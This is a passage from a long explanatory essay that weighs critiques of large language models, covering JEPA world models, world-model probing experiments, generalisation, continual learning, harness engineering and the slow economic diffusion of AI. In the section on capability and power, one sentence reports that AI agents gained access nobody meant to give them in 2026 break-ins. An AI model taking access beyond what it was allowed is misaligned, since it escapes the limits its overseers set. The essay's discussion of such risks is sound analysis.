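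A defender of LeCun can reply that a blind child still touches, hears and moves, and so finds out what happens to a cup at the edge of a table. That's reasonable, but it changes the argument, because if children learn how the world works by acting on it and noticing the results, the data rate of the optic nerve is irrelevant. Children also hear very little language by an LLM's standards. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound of 60 million words on what a five-year-old has heard, whereas 20 trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many. Something other than the amount of language must explain how children learn with so little of it, and it could be rich experience, inborn structure or both.

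*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) compared newborn chicks with vision transformers, which use the same type of network as LLMs. Researchers raised the chicks in chambers that contained a single object, then trained the transformers on a simulation of what the chicks would have seen. The transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles, much as the chicks did. The researchers point out that even a bare chamber supplies many different views as an animal moves around. This supports LeCun's view that ordinary seeing provides rich data, but it counts against blaming the transformer for the failings of LLMs, since here the transformer did well once it had the right data.

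Adding pictures to language training has helped less than one might expect. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) reports that no earlier model trained on both pictures and text had been shown to learn language more efficiently than a text-only model, and that three well-known ones learned word meanings less efficiently. The paper's own method did help, so how a system combines the two seems to matter.

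The biggest models no longer learn from text alone, so the claim that "text cannot teach a machine how the world works" could be true and still have little to do with current systems. LeCun responds that developers have added images and video in the wrong way. He tells Manyika that they "tokenize the world" by cutting each video frame into small squares, turning the squares into something like words and training a huge model to predict the next frames. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," he says. The dispute is then about how a machine should learn from video, and LeCun's proposal is JEPA.

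### How JEPA works

Suppose a video shows a ball that is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained to predict a single picture with the lowest squared error per pixel does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, a faint ball on each side. Text avoids this problem because a model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, but nobody can list a probability for every possible video frame.

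Modern video generators partly get around this by picking one plausible future at random, so the blurred ball isn't a decisive objection. LeCun argues more generally that most of what a camera records is detail that nobody can predict or needs to. He compares this with the gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

JEPA is meant to ignore such detail too. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, builds the image version from scratch. Its training goes roughly like this:

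1. The program hides part of an image. Call the visible part x and the hidden part y.
2. An encoder, f, turns x into a list of numbers, f(x), which serves as an abstract description. A second encoder, f′, does the same for y.
3. A predictor, g, receives f(x) and the location of the hidden part, z. It tries to guess the description f′(y) and never has to fill in the pixels.
4. The program measures the error, ‖g(f(x), z) − f′(y)‖², and adjusts f and g to reduce it.

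For video, the hidden part can be a stretch of later frames. Since the predictor doesn't have to reproduce every blade of grass, the encoders can leave the grass out.

They are also free to leave out everything. If both encoders gave the same constant output for every picture, the predictor could always be right, the error would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty in training a JEPA. The usual remedy is to stop training from adjusting f′ directly. Instead, its weights slowly follow those of f:

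new weights of f′ = m × (old weights of f′) + (1 − m) × (weights of f),

with m just below 1. This works in practice, though it is more of an engineering trick than a guarantee. A newer version, LeJEPA, instead requires the descriptions of different inputs to spread out in a round, bell-shaped cloud. A constant output would be a single point, so it would break the rule.

To plan, the system needs a predictor that also takes actions as input. The robot encodes its current camera view and a picture of the goal. It then tries out many sequences of actions in the world model and looks for the one whose predicted final description is closest to that of the goal. It carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan, all without generating words or images.

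This design risks discarding unpredictable details that matter. LeCun's gas example doesn't show this risk because the effects of individual molecules average out, so they can safely be ignored. But a robot about to fill a cup with hot tea needs to notice a hairline crack, even though few people could have predicted it. LeCun wants the encoder to retain as much information as possible while keeping the description predictable. Tests on real tasks are needed to show whether a trained encoder strikes that balance well.

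### Robots, and what AMI Labs has shown

Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop before he left the company, is the best-known test. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes a model with 1.2 billion parameters that first learned from more than a million hours of video and a million images, without any information about actions. Researchers then trained it on about 62 hours of robot data. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and move unfamiliar objects, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts, although the model had no training data from those laboratories. It also planned up to 30 times faster than Cosmos, an Nvidia world model that predicts pixels.

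Sixty-two hours is very little robot experience, so this is real evidence that watching video teaches something useful about moving objects. But the laboratories were controlled and the tasks were simple. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues report that for picking and placing they gave the robot pictures of intermediate goals as well as the final one, so people did part of the long-range planning. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

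Later work tries to remove that help. TuttoTech also covers H-JEPA, an October 2026 paper by Zhang, LeCun and others, which stacks several world models on top of one another. The top model predicts furthest ahead and in the least detail, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the model below. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) instead trains perception, prediction and control together. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, though it still fails more than half of the long tasks. When it has to imitate demonstrated behaviour, it is only competitive with established methods, so most of its advantage is over other JEPAs.

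LeCun's company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), has shown less than one might expect from its funding. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company is starting with fundamental research and shouldn't be expected to have a product in three months. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* notes that LeCun gave no date for a first model. LeCun, the company's executive chairman, and Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, both co-wrote the H-JEPA paper. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's aim but showed that current models remain brittle.

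*World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reported that in September AMI was being notably secretive about its progress. Early secrecy is normal for a start-up, but it conflicts with LeCun's own statement to Manyika that an unpublished advance isn't research, because "you can fool yourself". For now, AMI is evidence that investors take his criticism of LLMs seriously, but not that he is right. LeCun said at Brown that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

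Other groups combine the two approaches. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a world model from Abu Dhabi, released in November, that predicts in an abstract space as JEPA does but then turns its prediction back into video, so people can compare it with what really happens. Its developers agree with LeCun that text is not enough to teach practical skills, and compare relying on text to learning to swim from a book, but they don't share his aversion to generating pixels. So the case for world models could hold even if the case for JEPA fails.

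### Whether language models build world models anyway

All of this holds only if next-token prediction doesn't already produce a world model. In principle it could, since the best way to predict a description of events may be to track the events. Researchers have tested whether it does with small networks in artificial worlds, where they know exactly what a correct model would contain.

Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues did so with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). Players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained a network of the same type as GPT to predict the next move in millions of randomly generated games. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, in order, with no rules or description of the board. The network still learned to make legal moves almost every time,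 including in games from a part of the game tree that the researchers had left out of training.

To look for the board inside the network, they then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the state of each square from the main network's internal activity. Its error rate was only about 1.7%. But the probe might have computed the board itself, so the researchers changed the internal activity until the probe's output showed a certain disc as flipped, and let the main network continue. It now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. Its predictions therefore depended at least partly on the internal board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that a much simpler, linear probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

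Much like Bender and Koller's octopus, Othello-GPT was given only sequences of symbols, and from lists of moves it recovered the state of a board it never saw. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that it still doesn't know the squares refer to a physical board. But the result refutes the stronger claim that a system trained on form can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. The main limitation is that Othello is a tiny world in which the list of moves determines the position exactly, whereas a newspaper report only partly describes the state of a city.

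*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa, Chen, Rambachan and colleagues, reported a less favourable result for networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks could find routes between intersections that had not been paired in their training data, and nearly every turn they proposed was legal. The researchers then applied a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the rides have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. The networks often failed this test. When the researchers drew a street map from the networks' answers, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others.

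The faulty map hardly mattered until the researchers added detours to just 1% of the streets, which cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. A driver with a proper map would have found another way round. The same study found that an Othello network trained on random games had a coherent model of the game, while one trained on real tournament play did not. Random games cover many strange positions that good players avoid. It seems that a network can predict sensible behaviour very well without learning about situations that such behaviour never leads to.

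In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted new orbits with great accuracy. Newton explained such orbits with a force that grows with the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r².

If the network had found anything like this, it should have learned to predict the forces with a little extra training, but it did poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula to summarise its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law, and different samples of data gave different laws. Language models of the time also failed a version of the test, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times.

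The test measured whether what the network had learned carried over to a closely related problem, which is much of the reason for wanting a world model. It didn't require the network to state a force law, which might have been a harsh standard, since Kepler described the orbits correctly without one decades before Newton.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by Liu, Sanborn, Ganguli and colleagues, suggests that the failure came from how the network was trained. The researchers had a transformer predict positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to its training data. The transformer then learned to represent orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the immediate past, it developed an internal representation of Newton's force. The result gives both sides some support. Transformers can evidently learn physical laws from prediction, which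 counts against the view that the architecture rules it out. But the researchers had to do as LeCun recommends and stop treating the world as a string of tokens. They also had to build in an assumption about physics, the kind of help Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson".

The experiments make either extreme hard to defend, because a network trained on prediction can learn a usable model of a hidden world but can also predict almost perfectly with a bad one. The outcome seems to depend on how varied the data are and what the training forces the network to keep track of. More of the same text might therefore not repair a faulty map, but reinforcement learning that sends the network down unusual paths might. Most of these networks were small and trained from scratch, so it is uncertain how far the results extend to a model as large as GPT-6 Astra. The same standard should apply to LeCun's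 alternative. A robot that puts a cup in the right place four times out of five may have a sound model of cups or one as faulty as the Manhattan map, and researchers would have to put something unexpected in its way to find out.

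## The case that language models do not learn or generalise as people do

A network that had learned to route taxis through Manhattan did much worse once researchers added a few detours. Gary Marcus thinks such failures have a general cause, which he described in a 1998 article and in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In his view, neural networks are good at filling the gaps between their training examples but unreliable at applying a rule to cases unlike those examples. Other critics are more concerned with how LLMs learn. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to the amount of data LLMs need. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton object that LLMs learn mostly from what people have written and too little from the results of their own actions.

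### Rules that hold for any case

One of Marcus's examples uses binary numbers. Suppose you see these three pairs:

1010 → 1010
0100 → 0100
1110 → 1110

Marcus trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When given 1111, the networks tended to output 1110. Most people shown the same examples say 1111, because they take the rule to be "the output is the same as the input".

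The reason lies in how training adjusts the weights. Take the part of the network that produces the last digit, and let w be the weight on its connection from the last input digit, x. In the simplest such network, each example changes w by an amount proportional to

(output − correct answer) × x.

Since every training number ends in 0, x is always 0 and w never changes. The network learns to write 0 as the last digit, because that was always right. It also learns to copy the other three digits, but each digit has its own weights, so this doesn't help with the last one. A person who has the rule f(x) = x needs no example that ends in 1, because the x in that rule is a variable and can stand for anything.

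The network's answer is consistent with the examples, because "copy three digits, then write 0" fits them just as well. The question is why people so readily prefer the other rule, a tendency that seems to start early. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of made-up sentences with a pattern like "ga ti ga". The babies then paid more attention to new sentences that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that kept it, such as "wo fe wo", even though they had heard none of these syllables in the first two minutes.

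A network's design can supply some of what is missing. If one weight handled all four digits, whatever the network learned about the first would also apply to the last. Transformers partly do this, because they use the same weights at every position in a text and can copy an item from one place to another largely regardless of what it is. So the proof about simple networks doesn't hold for LLMs, and only experiments can show how reliably they apply rules.

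Critics often cite a 2024 study by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. Infobae's *La IA se volvió más confiable este año* (2026) reports that every model tested scored lower when the researchers changed only the numbers in school maths problems. Adding an irrelevant clause cut scores by up to 65%. Infobae overstates the result by calling it hard evidence that LLMs have never reasoned. The 65% was the worst case, stronger models' scores fell much less, and people also make more mistakes when a problem contains a distraction. But changing the numbers shouldn't affect the score of someone who has fully grasped the method, so the study does suggest that the models of 2024 relied partly on having seen similar problems.

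The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows what a rule can add. The player has to move a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any n:

1. Move the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disc to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 discs on top of it.

The Tower of Hanoi can be solved by applying the same rule to smaller and smaller stacks. The solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is 7 for three discs and 15 for four. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports a Tufts University study that gave robots a version of the puzzle with blocks. One system combined a neural network, which recognised the blocks, with a symbolic planner, which worked out the moves. It succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system.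 With four blocks, which it hadn't seen in training, the hybrid still succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural systems never did.

Marcus wants this kind of system, called neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic so that each does what it is good at. He argued for it again in the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022). R&D World contrasts his approach with that of Greg Brockman, who wants one model to handle everything, whereas Marcus thinks the mind has parts that work in different ways. The Tufts result is good evidence for a hybrid on problems with clearly defined moves, but weaker evidence on tasks such as handling a customer's complaint, where nobody can give the planner a complete list of the possible moves and their effects.

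### Chollet on the price of a skill

Marcus points to tasks that LLMs fail. Chollet's criticism applies even to tasks they do well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill by itself says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula also weights tasks by importance and averages over different ways of teaching them, but its core is

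generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test requires beyond what the training cases provide. If the shortest program that handles the training cases also handles the test, the difficulty is zero, and the system gets no credit for passing. Only information relevant to the task counts as prior knowledge or experience, and the two are added in the denominator. If two systems start with 0.1 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill in an unfamiliar game, but one needs 0.1 units of experience and the other 0.7, their denominators are 0.2 and 0.8. The first is therefore four times as intelligent at this task.

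Chollet's definition puts both prior knowledge and experience in the denominator, so it makes little difference which of the two we call an LLM's pretraining. The relevance of that training matters much more. Having read a million contracts makes an LLM's skill at drafting contracts less impressive, but it doesn't count against the model when it has to learn an unfamiliar game. An LLM could therefore be intelligent by Chollet's definition, but exam results would be poor evidence of it. Quick learning in new situations, which his ARC-AGI tests try to measure, would be much better evidence. Nobody can calculate a real system's exact score under the definition, because it measures information by the length of the shortest possible program, which no general procedure can find.

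In a podcast interview recalled in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet called LLMs a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years because LLMs drew money away from other approaches. He proposes searching for programs instead, with a neural network guiding the search. Given a few examples of a puzzle, the system looks for a short program that turns each input into the right output. With 100 basic operations, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible ten-step programs, which is too many to try. If a trained network could narrow each step to the three most promising operations, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 programs would remain, and a computer could run them all to see whether any solves the examples.

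Case and Danger show in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that such a search can be cheap. Their program uses pattern-matchers instead of a neural network and costs $0.000035 per puzzle. It solves only about 13% of one set of ARC puzzles, but combining it with a neural system worked better than using either alone. Its weakness, by the standard of Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", is that people have to choose the patterns.

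LLMs may also be starting to incorporate Chollet's proposed remedy. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his puzzles in December 2024, he suggested that it was searching through possible chains of thought, much as his own method searches through programs.

### Learning from what happens

Sutton and Silver raise a different objection in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system that learns by imitating people has no goal of its own in the world and never finds out whether what it said was right. It also can't easily become better than the people it imitates.

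Suppose the players in a collection of chess games choose move A in a certain position 70% of the time and move B 30% of the time, but A wins 40% of those games and B wins 60%. A perfect imitator makes the same choices in the same proportions, so it wins

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46%

of the time. A system that tries both moves and learns from the results will switch to B and win 60%. It might also find a move C that nobody in the collection ever played.

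Sutton and Silver want agents in general to learn this way. Such an agent would act in one continuous stream of experience over months or years, and its rewards would come from measurable results, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's resting heart rate. They prefer this to having a person judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, because a person can't reward a good idea they don't recognise. Their example of success is AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a program to check them.

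Developers already use reinforcement learning on LLMs, so this remedy partly describes what the field is doing. Sutton would reply that they add it to a model whose foundation is imitation, run it on tasks they have chosen, and then stop. That is true, but it makes the disagreement one of degree. The remedy is also harder to apply in medicine than in chess, because a chess program can play millions of games overnight, while a patient's heart rate takes weeks to change and has many causes. An agent that learned only from such results would learn slowly, and knowledge from text would help it considerably.

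The critics disagree about how much structure should be built into a learner. Marcus thinks learners need more, such as the ability to use variables. Sutton wants less and would let the agent discover such things through experience. Both can be right that LLMs fall short, but evidence for one remedy is often evidence against the other.

Ilya Sutskever's claim that the age of scaling is over is related to this argument. Transformer quotes him as dating the previous "age of research" from 2012 to 2020. When he made the claim in a 2025 interview, he said that models generalise much worse than people, and compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best, while the other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but even more so.

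Sutskever's claim is more modest than "scaling has stopped working". Defenders of LLMs can accept it and expect the next research idea to arrive in time, as reinforcement learning on LLMs did. He hasn't said in much detail what he thinks that idea will be.

### Learning after release

People keep learning after they start a job, but deployed LLMs "remain largely static", as Google Research's *The sleep framework* put it in October 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff of June, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*. Releasing a new model every few months keeps general knowledge fairly current, but an agent that has spent those months in one company's accounts department still won't have the judgement a person would have gained there.

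*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes one step of continual learning with the equation

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside the model, such as notes and reusable procedures, e is the latest experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. Most current agents change only s. Updating the weights is risky because the same weights store many skills, and training on something new can overwrite something old. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and it still has no general solution.

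Notes help, but less than one might hope. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, had agents work through series of related problems, once with their earlier experience and once starting afresh each time. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names. An agent that remembers what the names mean should need fewer and fewer queries, until the researchers rename the tables halfway through. They measured learning as

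(score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history kept in context, scored 25.4%, which means it gained about a quarter of the improvement available from experience. Giving the same model a notepad to manage lowered the score to 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system scored 8.6% and cost more than any other. A common failure was to reach a wrong conclusion early and keep it despite feedback.

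Those models were from the first half of the year. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* tested newer ones on 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments even with feedback and a second attempt, and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. These figures are harder to interpret because they mix learning with ordinary ability. An agent may fail the third assignment because it forgot the first two or because the third is hard.

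A November study separates the two better. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of small machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that had kept their experience were ahead of fresh copies by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Experience saved the agents time but didn't consistently improve their final work, whereas we would expect it to do both for a human researcher.

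Other groups are trying to change the weights. According to Inc. Russia, a Georgia Tech method called Synapse teaches a model about new events by having another model write practice articles and questions about them. It raised one model's accuracy to 79%, compared with 54% for a competing method. But the events were all invented, and the updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact numbers than a simple database search. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited its own weights and raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to at most 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, as continual learning requires. Google proposes a "sleep" phase in which the model absorbs new facts without losing old ones.

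All three projects work on LLMs. If one succeeds at scale, fixed weights will turn out to be a limitation that critics noticed early but that could be overcome without abandoning LLMs. If they keep failing, Sutton's view that learning has to be continuous from the start will look much stronger.

### Who gets credit for the harness

In an interview published on 7 November 2026, Marcus accused AI companies of hiding how their products work. Infobae reports his claim that since late 2023 they have built neurosymbolic systems by adding conventional programming around their models, while telling the public that progress comes from bigger models. "Now everyone does it, but nobody wants to admit it," he says. He thinks they do this out of pride and because a simple story makes it easier to raise money. He made a similar claim earlier in the year in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will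 Wilson*.

Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked on 31 March. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a "kernel" of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it a giant set of if-then rules that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised. He argues that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

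The charge of secrecy is weak. Infobae notes that OpenAI published an article on "harness engineering" in February and that people at Amazon and Google DeepMind openly use the word "neurosymbolic". One of them, Byron Cook, founded Amazon's automated reasoning group. In El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* (2026), he describes having an LLM draft a formal specification, which a logic engine then checks. Marcus has a point about vocabulary, since Infobae's columnist found no use of "symbolic" in the OpenAI and Anthropic texts he reviewed, and the companies call the approach software engineering.

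The more interesting reply is that the harness is simple compared with the model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, analysed the source code and found the usual simple loop at its core, in a different file from the one Marcus calls the kernel. The model decides what to do, while most of the code outside the loop handles permissions, storage and the limited space in the model's context. They cite an outside estimate that 1.6% of the code is "AI decision logic" and the rest is infrastructure.

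That estimate has become popular with both sides, but it counts lines of harness code and leaves out the model. Half a million lines of about 40 characters take up 20 megabytes. The weights of GPT-3, released in 2020, take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is 17,500 times as much. Size doesn't settle the matter either, because a small part can be essential, as brakes are to a car. Infobae describes an example from 2024, when OpenAI wanted a model to keep exactly to a required format. Training got it to 93%, and a rule that blocked every token outside the format brought it to 100%.

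Symbolic components differ in how much of the reasoning they do. A rule that stops an agent from paying a refund above $500 makes the agent safer to use but does none of its reasoning. Cook's logic engine does some of the reasoning, because it can establish that a specification holds in cases the LLM never examined. A Python program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is in between, because the computer applies the rule perfectly for any number of discs, but the LLM had to write the rule. Marcus counts all of these as neurosymbolic. By that standard, almost any LLM offered through a website is neurosymbolic too, so the success of such systems is little evidence of whether networks need symbols to reason.

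Some of the dispute is also about how much credit to give the model and how much to give the harness, which may have no single answer. Infobae reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to its memory features. Suppose an older, weaker model would score 1% with either harness. Improving the model first would add about 63 points and then the harness would add 35, whereas improving the harness first would add nothing and then the model would add 98. The adapted harness raises the score a lot, but only for a model that is already good enough to use it. The best score with the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, which Marcus's explanation doesn't account for.

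Changes in the harness over time should be more informative. If it mainly makes up for the model's weaknesses, better models should need less of it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface, he said, most of what remains is security, permissions and automatic checks. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, has moved the other way. *Harness Engineering* (2026) finds that Codex used to let the model decide how to organise its work, but has since added a planning mode, defined roles for sub-agents and limits on how they create further agents. Some of this is for safety, but a planning mode is closer to what Marcus has in mind.

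Marcus isn't satisfied with today's harnesses. Infobae reports that he calls the additions "patches" and says the field has to start from scratch. In his 2020 plan, combining networks with symbols was only the first step, and systems would also need explicit knowledge, sounder reasoning and models of the world. He can consistently hold this view and praise Claude Code if he thinks it has some of the right ingredients, badly put together. But then its success supports adding symbols to LLMs, not his claim that researchers must start over.

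## The case that AI will change society slowly

Marcus and the AI companies disagree about what makes a product like Claude Code work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think its effect on society depends more on how people use it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organisations change more slowly than models improve.

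Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on LLMs reaching a limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say it was strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They expect slow effects even if models keep improving rapidly, so in their view neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect support for their argument. Someone could agree with Amodei about what LLMs will soon be able to do and still expect most workplaces to change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's own agreement with Amodei would be limited, though, because they think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea.

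### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, which they adapted from a standard theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate them with software:

1. *Invention* produces a new method or ability, such as the LLM.
2. *Product development* turns it into something people can use, such as a code editor with a model built in.
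3. *Early adoption* is the period when individuals learn to use the product, for instance to make simple apps.
4. *Adaptation* is the reorganisation of work, institutions and laws around the technology.

Each stage has its own delays. A model that passes the bar exam can't yet do a lawyer's job, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a client often doesn't. Users also take time to learn. Almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, and the number of people with access to a model doesn't show how many use it or for what.

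Adaptation is harder to predict because it often requires many parties to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

People also have good reason to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis-warning tool on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and did much worse than its maker had reported. A hospital that knows of such cases will want to test a new tool for some time before relying on it.

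Computer scientists have a formula, Amdahl's law, that shows how much one slow step can matter. If AI makes a share p of a process s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve (round numbers, for illustration). If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (2/3 + 1/30) ≈ 1.43 times faster and takes 8.4 years instead of 12. Even if discovery took no time at all, patients would still wait eight years.

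Narayanan and Kapoor often find that AI speeds up a step that wasn't causing the delay. Earlier software has already made much office work faster, so the remaining delays tend to have other causes, such as regulation. In law and science, competition can also cancel out the time saved. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents in half the time, each may file twice as many.

### The electric factory

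People who expect AI to change society slowly argue from history, usually citing the electrification of factories. Around 1900, a typical factory had one huge steam engine. As Cal Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email*, it turned overhead shafts, which drove closely packed machines through belts and pulleys. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts. Nobody had to shovel coal any more, but the work went on much as before.

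The better design put a small motor on each machine. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shafts, and could stop one without stopping the rest. The change took decades. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of the economist Paul David's 1990 paper, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach half. The World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019) adds that electrification brought no notable gains for over three decades, then accounted for half of all productivity growth in manufacturing during the 1920s.

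Failure to see the better layout only partly explains the delay. David also pointed out that the old factories still worked, so replacing them early would have wasted money. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) studied individual plants in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. It found large gains from electrifying, but also many factories that didn't do it, and cites finance and infrastructure as reasons. These delays may not recur with AI, because a firm can subscribe to a model without a loan or a new power line, but redesigning the work would still take time.

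We also can't predict the length of the delay from one example. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) notes that productivity gains from computing and communications came faster than those from steam, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technology. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, accepts the comparison with electrification but gives equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which didn't come from radical new technologies, and to the information technology boom, which faded after about ten years. So history is much stronger evidence for some delay than for any particular number of decades.

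### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it. Power here means the ability to change things in the world, and it depends on permissions, money and legal standing as well as skill. A model may be able to write a perfect prescription, but a pharmacist won't dispense the drug without a licensed prescriber's signature, and improving the model wouldn't change that rule. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

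This usefully corrects the idea that a more intelligent system automatically prevails. But people can give AI agents more permissions, and a firm losing customers to a faster rival has a reason to let its agents act without approval. Agents can also gain access that nobody meant to give them, as happened in the break-ins of 2026.

Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They propose countering misuse through resilience, meaning better defences throughout society, which doesn't depend on their argument that AI will spread slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their economic argument but rejects their view of the danger.

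### What the adoption figures show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. A firm with three employees counts as much as one with 30,000, and any use qualifies as a yes. The survey therefore shows how many firms use AI, but not how much of their work has changed.

Research by the consulting firm McKinsey comes closer to the later stages. ITWeb's *AI's productivity paradox* reports that McKinsey found many organisations had adopted AI, but only 39% of respondents said it had any effect on company-wide operating profit. These are the respondents' own reports, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

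A National Bureau of Economic Research survey (2026), which ITWeb also describes, found even less. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent said their business was using AI, and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. Even if every firm reporting an effect used AI, that is only 11 in 69 users, or about one in six. But executives may not notice small gains, and the models were much weaker for part of those three years.

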